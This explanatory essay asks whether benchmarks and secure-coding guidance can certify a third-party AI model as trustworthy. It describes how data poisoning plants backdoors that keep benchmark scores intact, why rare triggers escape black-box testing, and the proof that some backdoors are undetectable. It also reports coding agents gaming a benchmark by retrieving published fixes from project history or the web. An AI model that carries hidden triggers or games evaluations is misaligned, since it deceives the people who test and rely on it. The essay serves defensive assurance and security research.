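# Whether safety benchmarks and secure-coding guidance can certify that a third-party AI model is trustworthy

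## What certifying someone else's model would have to establish

A third-party AI model is one that an organisation uses but did not train, and whose training it cannot inspect. Companies and governments are building more and more software on such models, and they want a reason to trust a model before adopting it. The easiest evidence to get is a benchmark score. Organisations usually supplement it with secure-coding guidance, which means putting security instructions in the prompt and then reviewing, scanning and testing the code the model returns. Certification is a formal statement by a responsible body that a specific version of a product meets a stated requirement. Whether benchmarks and secure-coding guidance could support it depends on the requirement, and the word "trustworthy" covers several.

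Suppose a company wants a model to write and revise the code of its payments software. It chooses an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. The model scores well on a coding benchmark and costs much less than its closed rivals, but its maker has not disclosed the training data. Real companies make this choice. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7, the default for all its engineers and cut its AI spending by nearly half, according to 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026). Booz Allen began the research for *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code* when a large commercial customer asked whether it could use Chinese models for coding.

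### How common the case is

The answer depends heavily on what one counts. Most measures count tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) draws on a service that passes developers' requests to models from dozens of laboratories. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* and the AI index of the data company Databricks draw on similar gateways. Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026) reported the shares from the Databricks index. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) estimates usage and spending across large companies; Menlo invests in both Anthropic and OpenRouter. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* looks at which businesses pay for platforms that serve open models.

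| Source | What it counts | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Tokens through its gateway, week of 23 November 2026 | 78%, up from 31% a year earlier |
| Vercel | Tokens through its gateway, July 2026 | 36%, up from 11% in April |
| Databricks, via Blake | Tokens sent to models that Databricks hosts, November 2026 | 30.9%, up from 7.3% in July |
| Menlo Ventures | Enterprise use, 2026 | 19% of usage, 4% of spending |
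| Ramp | Share of AI-spending businesses that pay for a model-serving platform, June 2026 | 5.8% |

Vercel's later data are higher still, with heise online (2026) reporting an open-weight share above 70% in October. But open-weight models are cheap, so a large share of tokens can amount to a small share of spending, and closed models still take nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter. Ramp's proxy would miss a firm that runs a downloaded model on its own machines. The direction of the trend is clear enough, but the level is uncertain. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026), who maintains a dashboard of such data, calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise".

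### What the company downloads

The download is a file of parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what text the model produces in response to a given text. A training program starts with arbitrary values for these numbers and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Most of that data is text and code, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, chosen to bring out some behaviour such as following instructions or refusing dangerous requests. Anyone who has the parameters can fine-tune the model again and pass on the result.

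A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its result is an average over those tasks. For example, Databricks built one from its own engineers' coding work and ranks models by the share of tasks they pass, how long they take and how much they cost. A model that passes 80 of 100 tasks scores 80% regardless of which 20 it fails.

A planted flaw is harmful behaviour that someone deliberately put into a model. One kind is a secret loyalty, which makes the model covertly favour a particular person or organisation. Another is a backdoor, which stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. For example, the payments company's model might write sound code until a prompt mentions one payment library, and then leave out the check that stops one customer from reading another's records. Triggers can also arise unintentionally. CrowdStrike, a security company, found that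 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote weaker code when prompts touched on topics politically sensitive in China, which could be a side effect of its training.

### Four claims in one word

When the company's security officer asks whether the model is trustworthy, the question could be about any of these:

1. Average competence: the model usually does the buyer's kind of work well enough.
2. No serious accidental weakness: there is no sort of input on which the model, through some gap or quirk of training, does badly enough to cause real harm.
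3. No planted flaw: nobody, inside the maker's organisation or outside it, has put harmful behaviour into the model.
4. Authenticity: the file that the company runs is the one that the maker released.

A model can easily have one of these properties without the others. For example, an authentic file can contain a flaw that its own maker planted, and a model with no planted flaws can still be very bad at cryptography.

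A benchmark measures average competence directly if its tasks resemble the buyer's. It gives partial evidence about accidental weaknesses, which lower the score if enough tasks expose them but barely change it if they are confined to one rare kind of task.

Benchmark scores are even weaker evidence against planted flaws, because the attacker has a reason to protect the score. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who wants the backdoor to work when the trigger is present and the model's behaviour and abilities to stay the same when it is absent. A good score on tasks without the trigger therefore does very little to distinguish a clean model from a competently backdoored one, since we would expect it from both.

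If the maker publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file, a company can check that its copy is authentic without a benchmark, by computing the copy's fingerprint and comparing the two. This guards against a real attack, in which someone fine-tunes a popular model to misbehave and hosts the altered version for download. But it doesn't help a customer who rents the model through a gateway, because that customer never has the file. OpenRouter, one such gateway, counted 131 companies running models on its platform, up from 78 a year earlier, and several of them often serve the same model.

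### Why undisclosed training data matters

If the payments company could see the training data, it could at least search for documents that pair an odd phrase with bad code. Without the data, it must rely on the maker's word that nobody planted anything. The maker can vouch only for what it knows about, and much of its data came from the web, where anyone can publish.

A large training set does not necessarily dilute one attacker's contribution enough to make it harmless. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they tried, up to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so the number may not apply to a subtle coding flaw.

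Even so, the finding removes a reason to think that scale alone offers protection. It also limits what disclosure could achieve, because an auditor with the full dataset would still have to find a few hundred documents in it. Disclosure would at least make that search possible and let others try to repeat the training.

Few makers go that far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. Fuller disclosure is possible, since a Swiss public consortium released the weights, data and training code of its national model. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44% of the 2026 research papers that relied on a single family of models used an open-weight one, but warned against treating the growing use of open-weight models as a move toward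 transparency.

### Thompson's compiler

The problem of trusting a product without having seen it made is older than language models. Ken Thompson gave the classic account in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He describes a trick with a compiler, the program that turns human-readable source code into a binary that a machine can run. The C compiler is itself written in C, so each version compiles the next.

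Thompson first altered the compiler so that it recognised the source code of the Unix login program and inserted an extra password that Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this, so Thompson then made the compiler recognise its own source code too and insert both alterations into the new binary. After compiling this version once, Thompson could delete the alterations from the source. Every compiler built from the clean source with the bugged binary would still carry the bug, "with no trace in source anywhere". Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and suggested in the lecture's subtitle that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more.

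The parallel with a model is close in one respect, because training turns data and code into parameters much as a compiler turns source into a binary, and a flaw can enter at an earlier stage that the buyer never sees. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from a company that sells tools for scanning code, draws this comparison and raises the question of how anyone would recognise behaviour that a model inherited from further back in its lineage. Such lineages are common. The coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on the open-weight Kimi K2.5, according to 凤凰网's *美国AI风投报告* (2026), so Cursor's customers take on whatever Composer 2 inherited from Kimi's training. By February 2026, 70% of new models adapted from an existing open one were based on a Chinese model, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026). The buyer of an open-weight model usually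 has only the equivalent of the binary, whereas Thompson's victims also had the source code.

The comparison fails at the next step, because people can take binaries apart. According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of online notes on Thompson's lecture, he carried out the attack and a colleague caught it. The compiler's binary grew by one byte every time it compiled itself, which led someone to debug it and rebuild it from lower-level code. A note in an annotated copy of the lecture points to a general countermeasure for compilers from a later doctoral dissertation, which involves compiling the suspect source with a second, unrelated compiler and comparing the results. A buyer who lacks a model's training data can't do this, because they have no source to recompile.

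In practice, nobody recovers a total description of a large program through reverse engineering, although Semgrep contends that it can fully describe what a binary does. But an analyst can find the instruction that compares a typed password with a stored one and see that a second password also works. No one can yet reliably do the equivalent with a model's parameters, where a single behaviour may depend on many numbers at once.

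Poisoned models also differ from Thompson's compiler in a way that helps the buyer. Recompiling the compiler from its clean source did not remove the bug, because the bugged binary put it back each time. What a model learns from poisoned data is, at least sometimes, less durable. When Souly and colleagues kept training a backdoored model on clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened.

### What a benchmark score is worth as assurance

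Assurance means evidence that justifies a stated degree of confidence in a stated property. Semgrep argued in July 2026 that benchmarks do not provide it. Makers can fine-tune a model to pass them, and no one has a reliable way to find a backdoor, especially one aimed at a particular user. Semgrep wants provenance (a record of a model's data, code, training steps and later changes) and independent auditors like those that conventional software already has. It also acknowledges that there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. That is only mildly reassuring, because the means of detection are poor.

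Semgrep's two complaints about benchmarks, cheating and dormant backdoors, are not equally strong. An outside tester can address cheating by using fresh tasks that the model's maker has never seen. This doesn't help with a dormant backdoor, because even an honest tester doesn't know the trigger. So the case against benchmarks is strong for planted flaws but much weaker for average competence, where a well-run private test is good evidence.

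Booz Allen goes further and would bar from American government and critical infrastructure any model that "cannot be proven trustworthy and reliable". It says in the same document that it has no proof that the flaws it found in Chinese models' code were intentional. The rule can be defended as a decision about who should carry the burden of proof when failure would do serious harm. But no maker, American or Chinese, can currently prove that its model has no planted flaw, so a rule applied evenly would exclude nearly every model. Semgrep is more consistent in saying that buyers should worry about every model whose lineage they cannot understand, wherever it comes from.

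A more moderate position keeps the benchmark as one layer among several. The benchmark screens out incompetent models with little effort, a fingerprint establishes whether the model is authentic, a provenance record would document some of its history, and code review catches part of what remains. Security engineers have long combined imperfect defences in this way. The argument depends on whether the layers miss different things. If someone planted a flaw that looks like an ordinary programming slip, the benchmark may never elicit it and the code scanner and the reviewer may both miss it, in which case the three layers provide little more protection than one.

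Others would not trust the model at all and would check its output instead. Coffee (2004) drew this lesson from Thompson in *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*, arguing that we should treat important systems as fundamentally untrustworthy and put independent limits on what they can do. For the payments company, this would mean handling the model like an unknown contractor, with no access to live systems and a review of every change. Any resulting certificate would cover the code and the checking process, and nobody would have to establish that the model is free of planted flaws.

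This is attractive for code that waits for someone's approval, but it gets harder as models act on their own. Automated agents sent 79% of the tokens on OpenRouter in November 2026. In October they called an outside tool in 80% of their requests, with a median of 8.5 seconds between requests. No person reviews work at that pace, and reviewing a command after an agent has run it is too late to stop it. A Booz Allen researcher compared the code in its study to a castle wall with no secret gate but with "weaker mortar", so checks that look only for deliberate backdoors would miss the weakness. If the company using the model has it review its own code, the reviewer may carry the same fault, as with Thompson's compiler.

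## What secure-coding benchmarks and guidance deliver in ordinary use

Most flaws in model-written code are accidental. The model leaves out a check, the program works anyway, and nobody notices until someone exploits the omission. Secure-coding benchmarks and guidance are meant for these flaws, so it makes sense to see how well they handle them before expecting them to help with deliberately planted ones.

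### How an exploit-based benchmark works

Early secure-coding tests had a model write a short piece of code, then searched the text for patterns that usually signal a weakness. The results can be misleading because code may contain a security check that never runs. Newer benchmarks run the program and attack it.

BaxBench is a simple example. Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *BaxBench*, described 28 small server applications and asked for each one in 14 programming frameworks, which makes 392 tasks. Each task has four steps:

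1. The model receives a description of the application and a precise specification of the requests it must answer, and writes the whole program.
2. The testers start the program and send it normal requests to find out whether it works.
3. They run attacks that security experts prepared in advance. One might hide a database command in a login form, and another might ask for a file outside the permitted folder.
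4. They count the program as a success only if it passed all the functional tests and withstood all the attacks.

The benchmark's attacks mostly use the same public interface as normal requests, so they can be run against any program that meets the specification, however the model wrote it. To pass, a program must both work and resist the attacks, because a server that refused every request would resist them all. In early 2025, the attacks succeeded against around half of the programs that worked.

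A successful attack proves that a program has a weakness, but a program that withstands every attack may still have weaknesses the attacks missed. The score is therefore an upper limit on how secure the programs are, and more thorough attacks can only lower it. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) used a language model to generate new tasks and attacks for the same kind of benchmark, and its security tests were more thorough than the ones the experts had written.

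Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A.S.E 2.0*, moved the method from new programs to existing ones, which is closer to what the payments company would be doing. They collected 144 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities from 51 open-source projects and made 145 tasks from them. For each task, they took the project as it stood just before its maintainers fixed the vulnerability, cut out the dangerous region, and asked a model to rewrite it from a description that doesn't mention security. They then built the project, tested it and attacked it. Each attempt gets one of four labels:

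- unbuildable, if the project no longer compiles or starts
- incorrect, if it fails a functional test
- correct but exploitable, if it passes every test and the attack succeeds
- secure, if it passes every test and the attack has no effect

The third label, correct but exploitable, matters most to a buyer because a normal test suite would accept such code. When six models saw only the file they were editing, 44.3% of their attempts fell into this category and 12.6% were secure.

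One task comes from an image library whose GIF reader once divided by zero on pictures of zero width, although the library's readers for other formats rejected such pictures. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rewrote the GIF reader several times, given different selections of the surrounding code. With four selections that lacked a zero-width check, its code passed all the tests but failed on a zero-width picture in every run. With a selection that included the check from a neighbouring reader, the model copied the check and its code was secure in every run.

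The tests were validated with unusual care. For every task, Yu and colleagues confirmed that the attack worked on the old version and failed on the repaired one, and that a program that refuses everything would fail the functional tests. They acknowledge that a failed exploit does not rule out other vulnerabilities. They measured part of what the tests miss by writing three variants of the attack for each of 40 tasks, for example by encoding the same malicious input differently. Of the programs that had resisted the original attack, 7.3% were vulnerable to a variant. The variants all targeted the weakness already being tested, so this figure excludes any other weakness in the same code.

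### What current models score

Developers now mostly use models as coding agents, with software that lets the model read files, run commands and test its own work. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading agents. Its benchmark, LSCBench, turns each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three tasks of different sizes: filling in a function, writing a file and rebuilding a larger part of the project. Between 73.6% and 91.3% of the results worked, depending on the model. The best model, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and resisted attack on 25.1% of tasks, and the others did so on 16.4% to 24.7%.

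In one task, Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a service that imports uploaded archives. The specification required it to read each entry as YAML, a text format for structured data. In one line of code, Kimi-K3 used the YAML library's default setting, which lets an uploaded file determine what kinds of program object the server creates. Its work was otherwise careful. It wrote 33 checks of its own, fixed a bug they revealed, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests, but it failed all four security tests because of that line. Two other models used the library's safe setting and passed all the tests.

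One success was weak evidence that a model would succeed again, since even the best model secured all three versions of the same vulnerability in only about 12% of cases. Performance also varied widely with the type of weakness. Across the six models, 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks, where the defence is usually a local check on a size or a pointer, were both working and secure, compared with 18.3% for access control and 0.7% for tasks where the program must withhold information. Wu and colleagues explain that a good programmer adds a bounds check without being asked, but who may see what is a policy that the specification never states. This should worry the payments company, because the check that stops one customer from reading another's records depends on such a policy.

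Results have improved over the past year. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, found that 79.3% of the working solutions in their benchmark were insecure. Endor Labs, a company that sells software-security tools, runs a league table using a version of this benchmark, and its results from September 2026 were considerably better. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, reported these figures:

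| Model and agent software | Works | Works and secure | Secure share of working patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 with Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 42.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra with Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 41.5% |
| Opus 5 with Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% | 29.7% |

The agents in the table had been given a basic instruction to follow security best practices, yet more than half of their working patches were exploitable. In one task that Fable 5.1 got right, the secure and insecure versions differ only in the order of two lines, and both pass every functional test.

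The score depends on the agent software as well as the model. Endor Labs measured Fable 5 at 19.0% secure in Claude Code and 29% in Cursor. Part of the score can also come from reusing a published fix. All these tasks come from public projects whose maintainers have published the fix, and an agent may have seen it in training or may find it in the project's history. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) describes how Endor Labs looks for such cases and removes confirmed ones from the scores. Endor Labs found 38 for Opus 5, 17 for Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra.

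Other measurements look more favorable. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), GPT-5.5 had a security pass rate of 68%, the highest of the eleven new models tested, though the average across more than 100 models over four years has stayed at 56%. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 67.1%, on *CWE-bench* (2026), which tests agents on defensive security work.

The top scores therefore range from 25% to 68%, probably in large part because of the choice of tasks. Wu and colleagues ranked most of their candidate vulnerabilities by difficulty and chose from the hardest. Benchmarks built from past vulnerabilities also test models on problems that human programmers have already got wrong. These scores don't show that three-quarters of everything Claude Fable 5 writes is insecure. Nor do they give a model's error rate on payments software, which a certificate of competence would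 need. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 149 papers on the security of AI for code and found that the benchmarks relied heavily on Python and toy problems, that there was little standardised security data, and that some test material had leaked into training. The 2026 benchmarks address some of this criticism by running attacks on real projects in several languages.

### Telling the model to write secure code

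The cheapest kind of secure-coding guidance is a sentence in the prompt. Four of the six models repeated all the LSCBench tasks with a request to make the implementation "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". Wu and colleagues found a large improvement in three of them:

| Model | Works and secure, no reminder | With reminder | Change in share that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | −1.5 points |
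| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +0.5 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +2.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | −3.2 points |

This is a large improvement for a one-sentence reminder, and it implies that the models could already avoid many of these flaws but didn't do so unprompted. Even with the reminder, though, every model still wrote insecure code for most tasks, and there was little improvement in withholding information or refusing to contact forbidden addresses.

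Yu and colleagues found a much smaller effect. A general security instruction raised the share of secure code by 1.3 percentage points and lowered the share of working code by 1.8 points, because some programs started to reject legitimate input. The two studies used different models and tasks. LSCBench also let agents explore the project and run their code, whereas the models in Yu and colleagues' experiment saw one file and answered once. A model with those limits may try to follow the instruction but have no way to find out which rule the project needs.

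BaxBench included a more informative instruction, called an oracle reminder, that names the weaknesses the attacks will target. No real developer could write it, since it requires knowing in advance where the code will go wrong. It is useful for testing how much instructions could help at best, but even with it, Vero and colleagues found that gains in security tended to come with losses in working code.

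The most favourable results for detailed instructions come from Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*. They tested eight models, mostly from 2025 and including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on three kinds of risky request. Some requests were vague about what the software needed, some omitted where it would run, and some asked for a feature that conflicts with good security, such as switching off certificate checks. Every model wrote vulnerable code more than 56% of the time. Vague requests had the highest rate, at 66%.

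Security-aware prompts then reduced the vulnerability rate by between 37% (for the small model Qwen3-4B) and 45% (for Claude Sonnet 4). Ma and colleagues do not state whether these are percentage points or relative reductions. From a starting rate of 60%, a 45-point reduction would leave 15%, while a 45% relative reduction would leave 33%. Their prompts were also much more specific than a one-sentence reminder. The improved prompt in their published example lists common Python risks, such as command injection. For requests that conflicted with good security, up to 19% of outputs went from secure to vulnerable after the extra guidance, and the net gain fell to 12 points. Scanners and expert reviewers judged the outputs without live attacks, so these results are not directly comparable with the other figures.

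Models often need facts about a project to write secure code for it. One of the vulnerabilities in *A.S.E 2.0* comes from OpenEMR, a medical-records system in which any logged-in user could once amend a patient's record. When the models received general security advice along with retrieved code, only one of 18 attempts was secure. Some checked only that the user had logged in, which the attacker had also done. Others required administrator rights, which locked out the clinicians the page was for. When the models saw the project's permission rule, 12 of the 18 attempts were secure. Over the whole benchmark, showing the models the relevant safeguards and the path of the attack raised the share of secure attempts from 12.6% to 24.8%. Experts who knew the vulnerability had picked out that code, so a developer without that knowledge should expect a smaller improvement.

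Flaws in existing code can also lead a model to write vulnerable code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) made 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. The tasks in each pair differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was safe or flawed. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the vulnerability in 91% of attempts when the similar code was safe and in 42% when it was flawed. The average drop across five models was 35.4 points. When the task was to write an independent application next to flawed ones, the drop was only 3.4 points, perhaps because the agent had less need to consult the existing code. Warning agents not to carry over bugs from existing code narrowed the gap in the C and C++ projects but did not close it. For independent applications, the warning also reduced the benefit of good examples, which suggests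 that the agents relied less on existing code in general rather than learning to pick out the flaws.

A security instruction can also improve the average result while leaving some users worse off than others. The company Hirundo found that a gap between customers persisted despite such an instruction.

### What the guidance documents ask of people

Guidance for developers mostly turns these lessons into routine practice. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Security-Focused Guide for AI Code Assistant Instructions* (2025) recommends giving the assistant standing instructions to validate all input, keep passwords and keys out of the code, build database queries from fixed templates and choose well-maintained dependencies. It also recommends asking the assistant to review and improve its own answer, but leaves the developer responsible for the result. This advice is sensible, and the experiments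 above suggest a way to strengthen it. The payments company should write down its own rules, including who may read which record and which function enforces that, because a general request for security does not supply them.

SP 800-218A (2024), from the American standards agency NIST, extends an existing framework for secure software development to AI models. It is meant for organisations that make models, build them into products or buy them. Among other things, it recommends that organisations check the integrity and provenance of a model they acquire, and scan and test it for vulnerabilities and malicious content before use. These recommendations are sound, but the document provides no test or pass mark that would establish the absence of malicious content, so a company can follow them and still not know whether a model contains any.

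*AI Data Security* (2025), published by the NSA, CISA, FBI and foreign partners, recommends tracking where data came from and using digital signatures to detect changes to it. A company that trains or fine-tunes a model can do this, but the user of a third-party model can only ask whether the maker did.

### How much scanners and reviewers catch

All of this guidance relies on a person or tool checking the code afterwards. *A.S.E 2.0* measures automatic scanners directly. Yu and colleagues ran both a scanner and an attack on almost 29,000 programs that had passed their functional tests. The scanners, CodeQL and Joern, trace the flow of data through source code without running it. They missed 40% of the programs that the attack broke and flagged 27% of those that resisted it, although some of those flags may point to real flaws that the attack failed to trigger.

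About 76% of the working programs were exploitable. If a team had discarded every program that the scanner flagged, 63% of the remaining working programs would still have been exploitable. A real team would start from a much lower rate, since these tasks concentrate on dangerous spots. But the scanners in the experiment also had an advantage that a real team would lack, because the testers chose scanning rules to match the known type of weakness.

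The same scanning rules did better on code written by people, missing 17% of the original vulnerable versions. This may be because the rules cover the kinds of flaws in the original code well, while the flaws in generated code are more varied. Yu and colleagues mention that the scanner missed slightly wrong size limits, where a check is present but incorrect. Booz Allen also reported that scanners missed flaws in the code it tested.

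Human reviewers also miss vulnerabilities. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a web application by hand. None of them found all its known vulnerabilities, and more experienced developers did not reliably do better. The application was small and the developers knew they were looking for security problems, so conditions were easier than in most workplaces.

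Models can also review code, and this is the only kind of review that easily keeps up with the volume. Sun and colleagues prompted agents to look for bugs in vulnerable code they had just written, and the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. When the agents were prompted instead to explain their choices, their explanations in 76.5% of cases were that the vulnerable part followed other code in the project. A second look is therefore worth the small effort it takes. But finding a flaw is easier than fixing it. No combination of model and agent software fully identified and repaired the vulnerabilities in more than 30% of the 353 tasks in *SecProbe* (2026).

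A different model may be a better reviewer than the one that wrote the code, because models don't all fail on the same tasks. In LSCBench, the best single model secured 25.1% of the tasks, while 44% were secured by at least one of the six models. All six failed on the other 56%.

### Whether checking the output makes trust unnecessary

If Coffee is right, a company that checks all the code need not trust the model that wrote it. Kahn and Hastings (2026) come close to this view in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*. They had ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini write nine office scripts in total and asked Claude Code to review them. Claude Code found flaws in every script, and nine of the 17 types of flaw appeared in code from all three tools. They conclude that organisations should ask whether code goes into use without review, rather than which tool to trust.

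The study's evidence is thin. The reviewer could list up to five problems per script and listed five every time, including items as minor as unused code. A reviewer trying to fill a quota would do the same, so the three tools may be less alike than they appear. But the argument doesn't depend on this study. A proof checker accepts a valid mathematical proof from anyone, so nobody needs to trust the author. Some properties of software work the same way. For example, a programming language that prevents memory errors prevents them no matter who writes the code.

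The argument works wherever the check is complete, which requires someone to have stated the desired property precisely enough for a machine to test it. Companies can do this for memory errors, but they have rarely done it for rules such as which clerk may see which customer's account. Models get these rules wrong most often, and scanners miss the mistakes, because the rules aren't in the specification. A company could improve both the model's code and the scanner's checks by writing the rules down and testing them, which is probably the best use of its time.

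For everything else, the checks are partial, and the share of flaws that gets past them depends on how much their misses overlap. The scanner misses 40% of exploitable programs and the agent review misses 30%. These figures come from different code, but they allow a rough calculation. If the misses were independent, 12% of flaws would get past both checks. If the scanner also missed every flaw that the agent missed, 30% would get past both, and the scanner would add nothing. Nobody seems to have measured this overlap on ordinary business software, so a company cannot multiply the two rates and report the result as its residual risk.

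Checking also takes more work as a model produces more code. Haynes estimated the cost for Fable 5.1's run in the league table. The model produced 156 patches that passed the functional tests, and 67 of them were secure, but a team would have to read all 156 to find out which. At half an hour per patch and $100 an hour, the review would cost $7,800, compared with $672 for the computing. The half hour is only an assumption, and Endor Labs has an interest in making the problem look expensive because it sells tools for it. The basic point still holds, because computing is getting cheaper while people's reading speed stays the same.

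In practice, developers review a declining share of the code that agents write, according to Sun and colleagues, who describe reviewing all of it as largely infeasible. They cite Google's statement that agents now generate 75% of its new code, and a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used coding agents daily at work. A policy that a person must carefully read every change may therefore go mostly unfollowed. A more realistic policy would reserve human review for the riskiest parts, such as payments and permissions, and accept weaker checks elsewhere. This is reasonable risk management, but it means the company is again relying on the model for the rest of the code.

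Checking the code also misses harm an agent does while it works. An agent could copy customer records to the wrong place during a task and still produce flawless code. Benchmarks don't capture this. In LSCBench, the agents had no network access, and the testers graded only the files the agents were allowed to edit, after copying them into a fresh environment. This is a good way to grade code, but it leaves out everything else the agents did.

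A company can limit such actions in advance by restricting what the agent can reach. The league table offers some evidence that this works. Compagna notes that Codex confined the agent to one directory and a set of approved commands, which closed most of the routes to the published fixes, such as the project's history and the web. The models running in Codex had at most one confirmed case of cheating each, compared with 17 and 38 for those in Claude Code. The models differed as well, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the restrictions. Restrictions are valuable because they don't depend on the model behaving well. But an agent that revises payments software needs access to at least some of that software, and restrictions can't eliminate the harm it could do with that access.

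### What a certificate could cover

Secure-coding guidance can reduce the number of flaws that reach customers, sometimes by a lot, and a company can justify following it without first deciding whether the model is honest.

Certifying the model alone would require it to produce insecure code at a fixed rate, but the rate depends on the agent software and the quality of the nearby code. A certifier could instead measure the model with specified agent software, prompts and project, though the result would lapse when the company changed any of them.

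A particular release of the payments software is a better candidate for certification. It doesn't change once it ships, the company can state what it must and must not do, and an inspector can examine the evidence for each requirement. If the company later uses the same model to write the next release, the old certificate doesn't justify skipping the checks.

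## What can be proved about testing for planted flaws

A company could also try to certify the model itself by testing it many times and counting the failures. Suppose the model fails on a fraction p of some kind of prompt, and a tester draws n of those prompts at random. The model passes every test with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This is about 5% when p equals 3/n, so a tester who sees no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

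If a model passes 10,000 random tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on similar prompts is below 0.03%. This is good evidence about ordinary mistakes but very weak evidence against a planted flaw with a rare trigger. If the trigger appears in one prompt per million, the chance that at least one of 10,000 random prompts contains it is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. The other 99% of the time, the trigger never appears, so the test results are the same whether or not the model has the flaw.

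*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the general rule. If a trigger appears in a fraction ε of test prompts, a tester needs at least ln(1/η)/ε tests to have a probability of 1 − η of meeting it. A 95% chance of meeting a one-in-a-million trigger therefore requires about three million tests. Endor Labs' run of Fable 5.1 produced 156 working patches and cost $672 in computing, so three million coding tests at a similar price would cost more than $10 million. A company whose agents send 100,000 prompts a day would meet the same trigger every ten days on average.

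Secure-coding benchmarks are far smaller. Even if a model passed all 392 BaxBench tasks, we could only conclude that its failure rate on tasks of that kind is below about 0.8%. Real models also often fail by accident, which makes a planted flaw harder to detect. If a model writes vulnerable code 10% of the time, a sample of 10,000 measures that rate to within about 0.6 percentage points, which is too imprecise to reveal a planted flaw that adds 0.03 points.

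### Why an attacker's trigger escapes the sample

The 3/n bound holds only for prompts like the ones in the test. For accidental flaws, it may be reasonable to assume that the tests resemble real use. But an attacker can choose a trigger that is rare in public tests and common in the victim's work. For example, the name of an obscure payment library might appear in no benchmark but in a fifth of the payments company's prompts.

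Srivastava proves a lower bound on the error this causes. Two models can behave identically unless the trigger is present. If one is clean and the other always fails on the trigger, their true failure rates at the payments company are 0% and 20%. As long as no test contains the trigger, both models produce the same results, so the tester has to give them the same estimate. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 10%, which is ten percentage points off for both models.

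Srivastava's general lower bound on the average error is (δL/4)(1 − ε)ⁿ, which is a little looser. Here δ is the trigger's share of real use, ε is its share of test prompts, n is the number of tests, and L is how much more harm the model does when the trigger is present, on a scale from 0 to 1. If δ is 20%, ε is one in a million, L is 1 and n is 10,000, the estimate for at least one of the two models will be off by an average of at least about 0.05, however the tester analyses the results.

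Choosing each test based on earlier results may not help much either. If the triggering inputs are scattered without any pattern, n tests have at most an nε chance of hitting one, whatever the tester's strategy. But many plausible triggers have a pattern, such as a company's name or a political topic, and a tester who guesses the right theme can do much better than random sampling.

The company can also test the model on its own past prompts. A trigger that appears in a fifth of them will turn up almost immediately, but the tester still has to notice that the resulting code lacks a check. Past prompts won't contain a trigger that depends on a future date, or a phrase that the attacker plans to send later through a support ticket.

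Srivastava considers a tester who has access to the model's internals and uses a probe, a tool that reads the model's internal activity and guesses whether the trigger is active. If the probe is right 90% of the time both with and without the trigger, about 62,000 prompts from real use are enough to estimate the failure rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. The trigger's rarity in public tests no longer matters. However, this assumes that the tester already has a working probe for an unknown trigger, and getting one is the main difficulty.

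### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no practical test exists for some backdoors. They imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a sample of applications, but the firm keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it.

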